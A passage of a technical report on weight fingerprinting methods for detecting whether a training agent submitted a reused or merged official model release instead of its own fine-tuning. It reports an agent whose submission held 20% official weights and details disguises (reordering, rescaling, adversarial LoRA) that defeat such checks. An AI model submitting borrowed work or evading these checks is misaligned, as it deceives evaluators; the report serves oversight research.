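*t*(*W*) = √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² + … + *σₙ*²).

This equals the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so the fingerprint records the overall size of each matrix. Plotted across the layers, the sizes form one curve for each of the seven kinds of matrix. To compare two models, the method stretches the shorter curves to the length of the longer ones, calculates the correlation between the two models' curves for each kind of matrix, and averages the seven results.

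The 20 pairs with a common base model all scored at least 0.997. Ten pairs of different-sized models from the same series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored between 0.45 and 0.93. The 27 unrelated pairs averaged 0.31 and never exceeded 0.62. The paper's total of more than 110 pairs counts each of these 57 pairs twice, the second time with a little random noise added to the weights.

The noise hardly affected the scores of pairs with a common base, but it cut the score of Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B from 0.62 to 0.03, and that of Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B from 0.87 to 0.43. The researchers had chosen a noise level meant to leave the models working normally. Scores near 1 therefore look dependable, unlike those in the middle of the range.

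He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, use only the gate matrix of each layer. They take its largest singular values (128 in the main experiment) and divide each by their sum, so that the resulting shares *s₁*, *s₂* and so on add up to 1. They then calculate

*f* = exp(−Σ *sᵢ* ln *sᵢ*),

which is roughly the number of directions that matter. If all 128 values were equal, *f* would be 128, and if one value dominated completely, *f* would be 1. The method divides the layers into eight groups by depth and averages *f* within each group, which reduces a whole model to eight numbers. The similarity of two models is the squared correlation between their sets of eight.

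In a first set of 29 pairs, nine related pairs scored at least 0.9727, six pairs involving pruned, quantized or otherwise modified models scored at least 0.9108, and 14 unrelated pairs scored at most 0.2288. In a larger set of 120 pairs, with a threshold of 0.9, the method missed three of the 30 related pairs and wrongly matched four of the 90 unrelated ones.

Four false matches are more than chance would explain. If the eight numbers were independent random draws, two unrelated models would reach 0.9 about three times in 10,000. The false matches probably occur because gate matrices change with depth in similar ways in many models, whatever their ancestry. The results also depend heavily on how many singular values the method keeps. When He and colleagues allowed at most 1% false matches, the method found 83% of the related pairs with 64 singular values, but 43% with 128.

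In July 2025, an anonymous group used a score of this type to claim publicly that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which Huawei denied. The group compared how the spread of the attention weights varied from layer to layer, a measure closely related to matrix size, and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. According to *modelDNA*, the pairs of unrelated models the group tested scored roughly 0.3 to 0.7, so 0.927 looked like strong evidence.

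*Who Built This Model?* later applied the same method to its 27 unrelated pairs. Five scored above 0.927, and the pair of Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B reached 0.956. Every pair with a common base scored at least 0.997. A score of 0.927 is therefore weak evidence of copying, though very long further training could have lowered the score of a real descendant.

### The choice of unrelated models

The choice of unrelated models affects how much an accuracy figure means. Models from different companies usually differ in shape, vocabulary, training data and settings, so a fingerprint that distinguishes them might reflect any of these differences instead of ancestry. It is harder to tell apart two models that have the same design and training data but started from different random weights.

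| Test | Related pairs | Unrelated pairs | What counted as unrelated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence test | 69 | 141 | Separately trained models with the same architecture | All related pairs found, even spread of p-values for the rest |
| Independence test, OLMo control | None | 1, at four stages | Same architecture and data, different start and data order | No false match |
| Weight cosine, small GPT-2-style models | 21 | 24 | Same architecture and data, different start | No errors |
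| Weight cosine combined with three other signals | 13 | 107 | Models from other families | No errors |
| Matrix size by layer | 20 | 27 | Models from other developers or families | No errors |
| Gate-matrix spectrum, larger set | 30 | 90 | Mostly models from other families | 90% found, 4.4% false matches |

The number of pairs can exaggerate the amount of evidence. The 27 unrelated pairs in *Who Built This Model?* are combinations of only eight models. The first 14 pairs from He and colleagues include Qwen2.5-7B against Llama-3.1-8B and against two fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The three scores are almost identical (0.016, 0.015 and 0.013), as expected, since they are essentially one comparison made three times.

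Thakur and Khoury give the most direct evidence that the choice matters. They trained eight small models with the same architecture on the same children's stories from different random starts, then made fine-tuned, pruned and quantized versions. Weight cosine separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly. A method that compared singular values did much worse. It scored a random related pair above a random unrelated one only 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These models have just 30 million weights, and the singular-value method differs from both of the 2026 spectral fingerprints. But neither fingerprint has passed a comparable test. The closest test used a subset of He and colleagues' pairs in which the models had the same depth and gate-matrix size. Related pairs outscored unrelated ones at least 98% of the time, but the models could still differ in data and training settings.

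Training also makes unrelated networks alike in some ways. Thakur and Khoury found that multiplying an MLP's outgoing and incoming matrices gives a similar pattern along the diagonal in all the trained language models they examined. A test based on this pattern alone did worse than guessing. Removing the pattern cut the average similarity of independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015, and what remained was specific to each model's ancestry. After this removal, Llama-2-7B had a similarity of 0.995 to its official chat version, 0.336 to the much more heavily trained CodeLlama, and no more than 0.0004 to seven unrelated models of the same architecture.

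Methods that run the models and compare their internal activations have more trouble with this. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured similarities of 0.61 to 0.80 between seven pretrained models, none of which descends from another. Replacing the weights with random numbers lowered the average similarity from 0.69 to 0.46, so training had produced much of the resemblance.

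Comparisons with other families are less of a weakness when checking a training agent, because if the agent submits a model unrelated to its assigned base, that model will almost certainly come from another family. The agent can't train a model comparable to Qwen3-4B from random weights in ten hours, and it is unlikely to find one online with the same design and data but different initial weights.

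### What a match establishes

A match shows that two models share an ancestor but not which came first, because swapping the two models doesn't change any of these scores. Zhu and colleagues point out that their test cannot distinguish a parent and its fine-tuned version from two models fine-tuned separately from the same parent. Zhang and Goldstein count two models as related even if they share only their random starting weights. *modelDNA* is designed to identify the parent, but it reports a tie when, for example, a model matches versions 0.1 and 0.3 of Mistral-7B about equally well.

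A comparison with the assigned base model is therefore useful mainly for catching models from other families, and a strong match with one of those families would confirm the result. The dangerous error in this check is missing a real relationship, because that would wrongly flag an honest agent. The gate-matrix fingerprint missed three of 30 related pairs at its 0.9 threshold, which would be far too many if it missed honest submissions at a similar rate. The independence test missed none of 69 related pairs, and its p-values were far below the threshold.

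A submission that does match the base could still be the official release or another team's fine-tuned version, because weights contain no record of who ran the training. Every test of this kind would give the same score to a file the agent produced by training and an identical file it downloaded.

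## Can the weights separate honest fine-tuning from a reused official release?

The official instruct release and an honest submission both start from the assigned base model and are trained separately, so both pass a test of descent from it. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to look at how each one differs from the base model.

Raw weights do little to distinguish honest fine-tuning from a reused official release. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compared official releases with their base models in eight configurations and found that the layers' cosine similarity was above 0.99 in all eight. Lineage scores are equally uninformative. *Who Built This Model?* applied four of these scores to official releases and to small fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B that the researchers had trained on Alpaca, a public set of instructions. Every score was between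 0.997 and 1.000.

The same paper offers a finer score, subspace alignment. For each matrix, it takes the 256 strongest singular directions in both models, measures the angles between the two sets, and averages the cosines of the few largest angles. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.976 against a version trained on a tenth of Alpaca, 0.889 against one trained on all of it, and 0.814 against Meta's official release. Two official Qwen2.5 releases scored 0.823 and 0.632 against their bases. The score reflects how heavily someone trained a model, so a very low value would be odd for ten hours' work. But it doesn't identify who did the training, and a somewhat larger honest run might well score as low as 0.814.

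### Comparing the changes

A more direct approach is to subtract the base and compare what is left. Let *B* be the base model, *I* the official instruct release and *S* the submission. The submitted weight difference is *d*ₛ = *S* − *B*, and the official one is *d*ₒ = *I* − *B*. Treating each as one long list of numbers, the evaluator calculates

cos = (*d*ₛ · *d*ₒ) / (|*d*ₛ| |*d*ₒ|) and *a* = (*d*ₛ · *d*ₒ) / |*d*ₒ|².

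The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and |*d*| is the length of a change. The cosine is the measure used earlier for whole matrices, applied here only to the changes. The projection *a* estimates how much of the official change is in the submission.

The table gives both numbers for five invented cases, with distances in units of |*d*ₒ|. Any training by the agent itself is assumed to produce a change 0.3 times the size of the official one and at right angles to it.

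| Submission (illustration) | Cosine | *a* | Distance from base | Distance from official release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched copy of the official release | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Official release plus an unrelated change a tenth the size of *d*ₒ | 0.995 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Even merge of the official release and the agent's model | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Merge with 20% official weights | 0.64 | 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.84 |
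| Honest training | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.04 |

In the even merge, *d*ₛ consists of half the official change, with a length of 0.5, and half the agent's, with a length of 0.15. Its length is √(0.5² + 0.15²) = 0.52, so the cosine is 0.5/0.52, or 0.96. The cosine alone makes this submission look almost like a copy, because the official change is so much larger than the agent's. The projection shows that only half of the official change is there.

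The 20% merge uses the same proportions that Du and colleagues found in Kimi Agent Swarm's submission. If the agent's own change were as large as the official one, the cosine would fall from 0.64 to 0.24, but *a* would still be 0.2.

The projection *a* equals the cosine multiplied by |*d*ₛ|/|*d*ₒ|. If a model has moved only 0.3 times as far from the base as the official release has, its *a* can't exceed 0.3, however similar the training was. This protects honest agents whose training changes the weights only slightly, as LoRA tends to. In the reinforcement learning runs in *What Broke & Why* (2026), LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning did.

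The evaluator still needs the test of descent in addition to these two numbers. An unrelated model of the same shape would also have a cosine near 0 with *d*ₒ, so it would look honest if the evaluator checked only the cosine.

### What honest runs look like

The zero in the last row of the table is idealised. Two random directions in a space of 1.7 billion dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.00002, but training doesn't move weights at random.

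*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng et al., 2026) provides the best evidence on separately trained siblings. It covers 160 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, descended from 16 parents. The cosine between two siblings' weight changes from their shared parent had a mean of 0.023 and a median of about 0.0006. Most of these models came from different teams using different data, so an honest submission should usually be easy to distinguish from a copied release.

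Three versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, uploaded from three accounts, were exceptions, with cosines of at least 0.9999 with one another. The names of all three include DPO, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Li and colleagues relied on the ancestry that uploaders had declared, and the declarations may be wrong here. If all three uploaders started from Alibaba's instruct release and changed it very little, each difference from the declared parent would consist almost entirely of Alibaba's post-training. Alternatively, the uploaders may have followed the same recipe with the same random seed. Comparing the three differences with *d*ₒ would help decide between these explanations.

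Two models supposedly descended from GPT-2, one named for the Malayalam language and the other for a collection of children's stories, had weight differences from GPT-2 with a cosine similarity of 0.965. These differences were about 400 times the size of another descendant's. Perhaps neither model descends from GPT-2. Subtracting the same wrong parent from two unrelated models gives both differences a large shared component, which makes the models look alike. An evaluator should therefore confirm that a model descends from its supposed parent before interpreting the difference between their weights.

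Between these extremes, the cosine was 0.39 for two fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B from different uploaders, and 0.58 for a Bulgarian and a Ukrainian version of Gemma from the same institute. Similar training data could produce values like these. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) applied the same distillation to a base model and to its post-trained sibling, then compared the resulting changes. The cosine was 0.73 for both Qwen3-4B and Olmo-3-7B, and 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B. An honest agent whose data resembled the developer's might likewise change its model's weights partly in the same direction as the official release.

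For LoRA, the cosine also depends on technical choices, and it can be low even when two training runs were nearly identical. In *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models*, Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) found that LoRA additions for image models had a mean absolute cosine of 0.424 when trained on the same model and task with different random seeds, compared with 0.001 when the starting models differed. But *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) reports that changing the seed made LoRA additions practically orthogonal, although their predictions had a correlation of 0.934. One of LoRA's two thin matrices starts out random and barely changed during training in that experiment, so each seed confined the additions to different directions.

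An evaluator can deal with this by doing its own honest runs with the same base model, task and time limit, and recording the cosine and *a* for each training method. *Model Stock* (2024) gives some reason to expect consistent results. It fine-tuned an image model repeatedly with different seeds and found little variation in the resulting models' distances from the starting weights or in the angles between the models.

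Calibration matters most when the borrowed share is small. Suppose an honest change is 0.3 times the size of the official one and has a cosine of 0.73 with it, as high as in the distillation experiment. Its *a* is then 0.22, slightly more than that of the 20% merge in the table, so an evaluator could not tell the two apart from *a* alone. An untouched copy is much easier to detect, because similar data would not come close to producing both a cosine of 1 and an *a* of 1.

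None of these studies used submissions from training agents. No one has yet measured how often the method would flag an honest agent or miss a dishonest one.

### The rank check

The rank of the weight difference can also show how someone trained the model. A matrix's rank is the number of its nonzero singular values, and a single LoRA run at rank *r* produces a weight difference of rank at most *r*. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) extends this to siblings. If two models are trained from one parent with LoRA at ranks *r*₁ and *r*₂, the difference between their weights has rank at most *r*₁ + *r*₂.

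Official releases look quite different. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) examined the instruct versions of Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B and found that nearly every matrix, except Gemma's embedding table, differed from the base at full rank or close to it. This is not just an effect of rounding, because full fine-tuning on code in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) produced differences with much the same spectrum as the weights themselves, and capturing 90% of the variance took about 2,000 of 4,096 singular directions.

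The check is most useful when the evaluator applies it to both possible starting models. Suppose an agent says it used LoRA at rank 16. If it started from the assigned base, *S* − *B* has rank at most 16 and *S* − *I* has a high rank. If it started from the official release, the ranks are reversed. The second pattern would be strong evidence of substitution, because honest training from the base could produce it only by reproducing almost all of the official release's changes to the base weights.

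Checking for unchanged tensors takes even less computation. *What Broke & Why* reports that LoRA left the embedding and output layers bit-for-bit identical to the starting model's. Official post-training changes almost every tensor. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* reports that only two of 339 tensors, both small, were identical before and after post-training in Qwen2.5-7B, and none of 291 were in Llama-3.1-8B. If an agent applied LoRA to the official release, some tensors' hashes would therefore normally match the release and not the base.

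When a LoRA change is added to weights stored in 16 bits, the result is rounded, and the tiny rounding errors usually have full rank. The evaluator therefore has to count only singular values above a threshold, as Horwitz and colleagues do. If the training changed the weights very little, rounding may hide the change's low rank.

Several honest choices can also produce a high rank, most obviously full fine-tuning. Rank and colleagues found that agents mostly use supervised fine-tuning, often with LoRA, but PostTrainBench doesn't require LoRA. Combining adapters, the separate additions that LoRA runs produce, also raises the maximum rank. Watanabe and colleagues added up seven rank-16 adapters, which gives a rank of up to 112, and an agent that trains and merges four in succession can reach 64. Both are far below the full rank of a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix, but an evaluator expecting exactly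 16 would wrongly flag the model.

A low rank doesn't prove that the agent used LoRA. *Behemoth* (2026) used full fine-tuning to change a single fact in a small model, and fewer than 40 of 256 directions captured 95% of the change in a matrix. Very narrow full fine-tuning can therefore look like LoRA. The rank check is best at testing a declared method. A full-rank difference contradicts an agent's claim that it ran LoRA once, but it is expected if the agent said it fine-tuned every weight.

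One existing audit already relies on the shape of the base-to-candidate difference, though for another purpose. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, looks for models whose tendency to refuse harmful requests someone has removed. For each matrix, the audit calculates the share of the squared difference that lies along its strongest singular direction:

*E*₁ = *σ*₁² / (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² + … + *σₙ*²).

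In a test on 57 altered models and 37 harmless variants, ranking by this share placed a random altered model above a random harmless one 90% of the time. Adding a measure of internal activations raised the figure to 95%. When Hurtado compared an altered Qwen3 instruct model with its real parent, the share was 1.0, so a single direction accounted for the whole edit. Against the pretrained base, the share fell to 0.77 because the difference also included Alibaba's post-training. As in the rank check, the difference is simplest when measured from the true parent. Hurtado's audit needs a trustworthy reference model, which an evaluator who assigned the base already has.

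### Child or sibling of the official release

Researchers who reconstruct model family trees face a similar question about many models at once, usually without knowing which model came first. Horwitz and colleagues connect the models whose weights are closest and use the number of extreme weights to decide which is the parent. On four collections of 105 image models each, they got 83% to 100% of the connections right. They also fine-tuned one image model three times, changing only the seed, and each result was closer to the parent than to its siblings. The same should hold for an honest submission, as in the last row of the table above.

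The rule for finding the parent worked less well on language models. When Li and colleagues tried it, it correctly identified the parent in 74.4% of parent-child pairs and found the original ancestor in only three of 16 families. Their own method adds a third model from the family as a witness. The weight changes that lead from a parent to two of its children point in nearly unrelated directions. But the changes that lead from one child to the parent and to the other child point in similar directions, because both undo the first child's training. With one witness, this method correctly identified the parent 95.3% of the time.

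With a training agent, there is rarely doubt about which model came first, because the official release was online before the run began. The evaluator needs to determine whether the submission was trained from that release (a child) or separately from the same base (a sibling). Li and colleagues also tested this distinction, and their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two types of pair) was 82.4%, which is too low to support an accusation. But their test does not assume a known base, whereas an evaluator can use the assigned base as a reference.

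With the sizes used in the table, the directions from the official release to an honest submission and to the base are similar, with a cosine of 0.96. If the agent fine-tuned the official release in an unrelated direction, the cosine is 0. This check misses merges, because any weighted average of the official release and the agent's own model lies on the straight line between them, and so in the same direction from the official release as the agent's model. The evaluator still needs *a* to measure the official release's share of the merge.

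*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reconstruct a family tree of models without seeing their weights. The method is intended for customers who pay a contractor to fine-tune a specified base model and can only query the result. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to its training examples, and models fine-tuned from it inherit the increase. Using those examples, the method identified the right parent 74% of the time in 25 small trees, where guessing would usually be right about 17% of the time. It requires a complete set of models and tasks and does not cover merged models. Developers seldom publish all their post-training data, so an evaluator who has the weights would do better to compare them directly.

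### Finding the ingredients of a merge

Ordinary weight similarity can't reveal the proportions of a merge. In one example from *AttnDiff* (2026), a merged model had a similarity of about 0.999 to each of its three parents. The models share most of their weights, so the score mainly reflects their common base rather than each parent's contribution.

*modelDNA* solves this by fitting a mixture whose shares add up to 1. Subtracting the base then leaves

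*d*ₛ ≈ *β*₁*d*₁ + *β*₂*d*₂ + …,

where *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on are the candidates' weight differences and the *β*s are their shares. The base has whatever share remains. With the official release as the only candidate, the best-fitting *β* is simply *a*.

Some people publish the exact recipes for their merges, so the recovered proportions can be checked against them. For NeuralPipe-7B, whose proportions vary from layer to layer, the recovered proportions for the attention matrices had a correlation of 0.999 with the published ones. For Monarch-7B, mixed from three models in proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, every estimate was within 0.011 of the true value.

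An extra candidate nearly always improves the fit a little, so finding the best-fitting shares doesn't show that a model is a merge. *modelDNA* therefore measures how much of the error left by the best single candidate disappears when it fits a mixture. The score is close to 1 for an exact merge, around 0.4 for a merge that someone fine-tuned afterwards, and around 0.25 for ordinary siblings that are not merges. The tool reports a merge only at 0.30 or above. Monarch-7B scored 0.219, so the tool labelled it ambiguous even though it had estimated the shares almost perfectly. Monarch-7B's creator had used a merging method that randomly drops part of each parent's change, which leaves a lot of noise.

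The margin between 0.25 and 0.30 is narrow for an accusation, but an evaluator may have better candidates for the fit than an outsider would. If the workspace still contained the four checkpoints that Kimi Agent Swarm had averaged, the fit could include them alongside the official release. Checkpoints from one agent's runs may be so similar that the fit can't estimate each one's share. That wouldn't matter much if they differed clearly from the official release, because the evaluator mainly needs to know the release's share.

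### Donors missing from the list

All these comparisons need a candidate model. The official release and the developer's later versions are easy to include, but other teams' fine-tuned versions are harder to cover. If an agent submits one that another team trained directly from the assigned base, its cosine with *d*ₒ will probably be close to 0, just as it would be for honest work. With LoRA, even the rank check would be consistent with the agent's account.

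An evaluator can sample the more popular donors in advance. *modelDNA* takes about two minutes to sample a 7-billion-weight model and stores the result in about 1.5 megabytes, so a thousand fine-tuned versions of the assigned base would take roughly 33 hours and 1.5 gigabytes. Finding every version is harder, since Horwitz and colleagues report that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face give no information about their ancestry. And no list can include a private model, such as one left over from another run.

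An incomplete list of candidates can also mislead. *modelDNA* tested the tool on a list that included a model's grandparents but not its real parent, and the fit assigned one grandparent a share of 0.44. The tool did not call the model a merge, but someone reading only the shares could have concluded that it was a merge in those proportions.

The evaluator can still detect some unlisted donors. If another team built its model on the official release, most of *d*ₒ is still in the weights, and *a* will be close to 1 even though the evaluator has never seen that model. A donor from outside the base's family fails the test of descent, so the evaluator can reject the submission without knowing where it came from.

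## Do weight tests still work when the origin is deliberately hidden?

The comparisons described so far work on models that nobody has tried to disguise. An agent could try to hide its model's origin by rearranging the weights so that the stored numbers change but the outputs do not. It could also train the model further, prune it (remove some of the weights) or change its architecture. These changes often make the model worse and take longer than rearranging the weights, which needs very little computing time.

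### Same outputs, different numbers

The simplest disguise is to reorder the hidden units. The exact test from Zhu and colleagues makes its shuffled copies the same way, so a submission reordered after training no longer stands out from them, and its p-value will probably look like that of an unrelated model. Many designs also allow rescaling, such as doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it, so that the two changes cancel.

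Either change can defeat a plain comparison, which matches the two models' weights by position. Thakur and Khoury shuffled the MLP units in fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, which lowered the models' cosine similarity to their base models by 0.93 to 0.99. Tang and colleagues reordered the attention blocks and the channels that carry information from layer to layer, as well as the MLPs. The cosine similarity between the reordered model and its original was 0.09 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B, both lower than the similarity between Llama 3 and Mistral, which are unrelated.

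Spectral fingerprints survive reordering because it leaves singular values unchanged, but rescaling alters those values. When Thakur and Khoury rescaled small networks, even mildly, a comparison of singular values rated every related pair as less similar than every unrelated pair. An evaluator who looked for rescaling might well notice it, because the rescaled copies differed more from their originals than independently trained networks did. *Who Built This Model?* reports robustness checks for quantization, pruning, merging and distillation, none of which is this type of disguise.

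### Quantities that survive rearrangement

Some combinations of weights stay the same however someone rearranges the individual matrices. The attention block provides a simple example. To calculate how strongly one token influences another, the model multiplies one token's vector by a query matrix *Q* and the other's by a key matrix *K*, then takes the dot product of the results. In the basic design, the two matrices affect this calculation only through the product *QK*ᵀ. For any invertible matrix *C*, replacing *Q* with *QC* and *K* with *K*(*C*⁻¹)ᵀ therefore changes nothing:

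(*QC*)(*K*(*C*⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = *QCC*⁻¹*K*ᵀ = *QK*ᵀ.

In the following invented case, the disguise swaps the two columns of each matrix and rescales them in opposite directions.

| | Original rows | Disguised rows | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Q* | (2, −1) and (1, 3) | (−2, 1) and (6, 0.5) | 0.10 |
| *K* | (1, 2) and (4, −1) | (1, 2) and (−0.5, 8) | −0.13 |
| *QK*ᵀ | (0, 9) and (7, 1) | (0, 9) and (7, 1) | 1 |

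Someone who compared the two models' *Q* matrices, and then their *K* matrices, would conclude that the models were unrelated, even though the product of *Q* and *K* is identical in both.

Reordering the channels between layers only rearranges the rows and columns of *QK*ᵀ, so its singular values, 9.13 and 6.90 in this example, stay the same. *SELF* uses these singular values as a fingerprint, together with the eigenvalues of *Q*ᵀ*K*, which also do not change under either kind of rearrangement. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a direction that it does not turn.) The method takes the 256 largest of each from the first eight layers, scales each list to length 1 and adds up the absolute differences between two models. It counts the models as related if the total is below 24.

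In a test on OPT-1.3B, a fairly small and old model, reordering changed the entries of the query matrices by a total of about 2.7 million but changed the fingerprint by only 0.0049. A more general disguise, applied to all eight layers, changed the fingerprint by 0.026. Thakur and Khoury's score works on the same principle and uses the product of an MLP's outgoing and incoming matrices. Shuffling the units of the four public models changed the score by less than one part in ten million.

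An invariant protects only against the changes it covers. HuRef's matrix products survive simple rearrangements, but Zhu and colleagues found other disguises that defeat HuRef. Thakur and Khoury acknowledge that rotating the channels between layers would defeat their score, but argue that this would change the output of widely used models. Zhang and Goldstein, however, count rotations among the changes that leave a model's function intact.

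### Matching units by their activity

Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for models that someone may have disguised. It runs both models on the same text and uses the results to match up their hidden units, so it makes no assumption about the order of those units.

In the MLPs of Llama, Qwen and most other current language models, each unit has two sets of incoming weights. One set produces a gate value and the other an up value. The model passes the gate value through a fixed function, then multiplies the result by the up value. Because both values must belong to the same unit, someone who reorders the gate weights must reorder the up weights in the same way.

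The test pairs the units of the two models twice, once by the similarity of their gate values across the text and once by the similarity of their up values. Suppose the gate values pair units 1, 2, 3 and 4 of one model with units 3, 1, 4 and 2 of the other. If the models are related, the up values should produce the same pairing, whatever order the units are in, while for unrelated models the two pairings should agree only by chance. A rank correlation measures the agreement in each layer, and Fisher's method combines the p-values across layers, as in the exact test.

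The test gave values of at most 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ for every related pair among the 21 Llama-style models. For the 141 unrelated pairs, the values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as real p-values would be. The researchers also tried to defeat the test by replacing an MLP in Vicuna, a descendant of Llama 2, with one twice as wide that they had trained from scratch to imitate the original. They repeated this separately for each of the 32 layers, and the replaced layer still matched Llama 2 every time.

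The test also works on models of different shapes. Meta made Llama-3.2-3B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B, and the test identified which layers of the larger model the smaller one's layers probably came from.

In exchange, the evaluator gives up the exact p-value. Zhu and colleagues only conjecture that the gate and up weights must move together, and cannot list every change that would preserve a model's output. For the two OLMo models, which were trained separately on the same data, the test gave values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03 at successive stages of training. Four independent random values would include one as low as 0.03 about 10% of the time, so this is not a clear false match. But the values fell at every stage, and without a guarantee, the evaluator cannot rule out a trend.

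The test also takes more computation than comparing files, because the evaluator has to run both models and pair thousands of units in every layer. For a design without gate values, such as GPT-2, the evaluator must first train substitute MLPs that have them. An evaluator with a handful of submissions can easily do this. A more serious limitation is that the test, like the exact one, cannot tell whether one model was derived from the other or both were derived from a third.

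### Further training, pruning and restructuring

A fingerprint can survive reordering of a model's weights but fail after further training. Tang and colleagues measured HuRef's invariant score at 1.00 after every reordering they tried, but at only 0.02 between Llama 2 and CodeLlama, which had trained on a further 500 billion tokens. Plain cosine similarity stayed at 0.53 for CodeLlama but collapsed under reordering. Such scores also depend on how researchers implement a method. *SELF*, for example, reprints a HuRef score of 0.26 for the same pair of models.

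Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, adapt an approach from brain imaging, where researchers look for regions that tend to be active together. Their Functional Network Fingerprint runs two models on ten passages of text and finds 64 groups of units in each whose activity rises and falls together. It then correlates each group in one model with each group in the other, token by token. The score is the highest of these 4,096 correlations, and the team treats a score above 0.5 as strong.

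The table sets these scores beside the distances from *SELF*. Low distances and high scores both indicate a relationship.

| Comparison | *SELF*, distance | Liu and colleagues, score |
|---|---|---|
| Official chat or instruct release and its base | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.95 to 0.96 |
| CodeLlama and Llemma against Llama 2 models | 12.7 | 0.83 to 0.92 |
| Pruned models | 2.8 to 23.3 | 0.50 to 0.97 |
| A merged model and its three ingredients | 2.1 to 2.2 | 0.84 to 0.96 |
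| Models with reordered weights | 0.005 | Over 0.99 |
| Mistral-7B and versions with added layers | Not tested | 0.57 to 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and smaller models in its series | Not tested | 0.46 to 0.54 |
| Unrelated models | 34.5 and above | 0.17 to 0.38 |

*SELF* separates related from unrelated models well, but one pruned model came very close to the threshold of 24. This version of Llama 2, cut down to 1.3 billion weights with no training afterwards, had a distance of 23.3. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the LeaFBench benchmark, 99.6%, and then reported that accuracy as their result. Any threshold between 22 and 26 gave over 99%, but at 22 the method would have missed the pruned model. It did miss a merged model that contained only a small share of TinyLlama's weights, so it may be unreliable on merges.

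The scores from Liu and colleagues are harder to interpret. Some heavily pruned descendants of Llama 2 scored between 0.50 and 0.62, and so did the versions of Mistral-7B with added layers. But Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.54 against the 3-billion-weight model in its series and 0.58 against the older Qwen1.5-7B. Liu and colleagues count these as correct family matches, although models in a series need not share weights. A score of 0.55 could therefore mean either that someone copied and altered the weights or that one company trained two models in similar ways.

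Robustness is also of little use if a test matches unrelated models. Tang and colleagues compared several methods on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. REEF, which compares internal activations, classified every pair as related. AttnDiff, which compares attention patterns, wrongly matched 71% of the unrelated pairs. Their own method, which measures how much each layer changes the model's internal representation of a text, classified every pair correctly. It also gave scores above 0.999 to six fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, including CodeLlama, and at least 0.88 to six pruned ones.

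### What it costs to push a fingerprint away

Most of the changes in the table had ordinary purposes, such as adapting a model to programming or making it smaller. A harder test is to train a model specifically to lose its fingerprint while keeping its abilities.

*SELF* tested this on Llama-2-7B, both with and without ordinary text in the training to preserve the model's abilities. The paper measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, and treated 60 as the acceptable limit. By the ninth step the model had deteriorated badly, but its fingerprint was still at a distance of less than 17 from the original. *SELF* also tried to make the model's fingerprint resemble Qwen2.5-7B's. Perplexity reached 4,071 on one test, while the fingerprint stayed at a distance of about 6 from Llama 2's and 53 from Qwen's.

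The model broke down within a few steps, which suggests a crude attack, so this experiment is weak evidence of how much damage a more careful one would do. Thakur and Khoury report much less damage from an attack on their own score. In a small network, lowering the score to the level of unrelated models reduced the network's usefulness by 1.5%, and keeping the score reliably below that level reduced usefulness by 12%. They warn that the result may not apply to other architectures or attacks. Liu and colleagues report no attack of this kind, so there is no comparable figure for the Functional Network Fingerprint.

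Losing 12% might well be worthwhile for an agent whose own training has failed. If an agent submitted an official release in PostTrainBench and lost 12% of its score, it would still score about 45%, far more than the best agent achieved. This is only a rough comparison, because losses in a small network don't translate directly into benchmark scores.

Ordinary training would need far longer than ten hours to hide a model's origin, but an attack aimed at a particular fingerprint takes much less time. Tang and colleagues ran theirs for 1,000 steps of LoRA training on Falcon3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, and an agent in PostTrainBench should be able to train at that scale.

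The attack succeeded only on texts the attacker knew. The fingerprint depends on the texts the evaluator runs through the model, and the attacker trained against a substitute set. Similarity to the original model fell towards −1, the lowest possible value, on the substitute set, but stayed above the threshold of 0.5 throughout on the evaluator's private texts. Stronger attacks mainly made the models worse. An evaluator who uses this type of test should therefore keep the texts secret from the agent.

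Secret texts create a different problem, because the evaluator could choose ones that make an honest submission look copied. *SELF* raised HuRef's similarity between two unrelated models from 28% to 95% by searching for suitable input, without changing either model. An evaluator can guard against both problems by choosing the texts before the run and publishing their hash, then revealing the texts in a dispute.

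### Disguising a sibling

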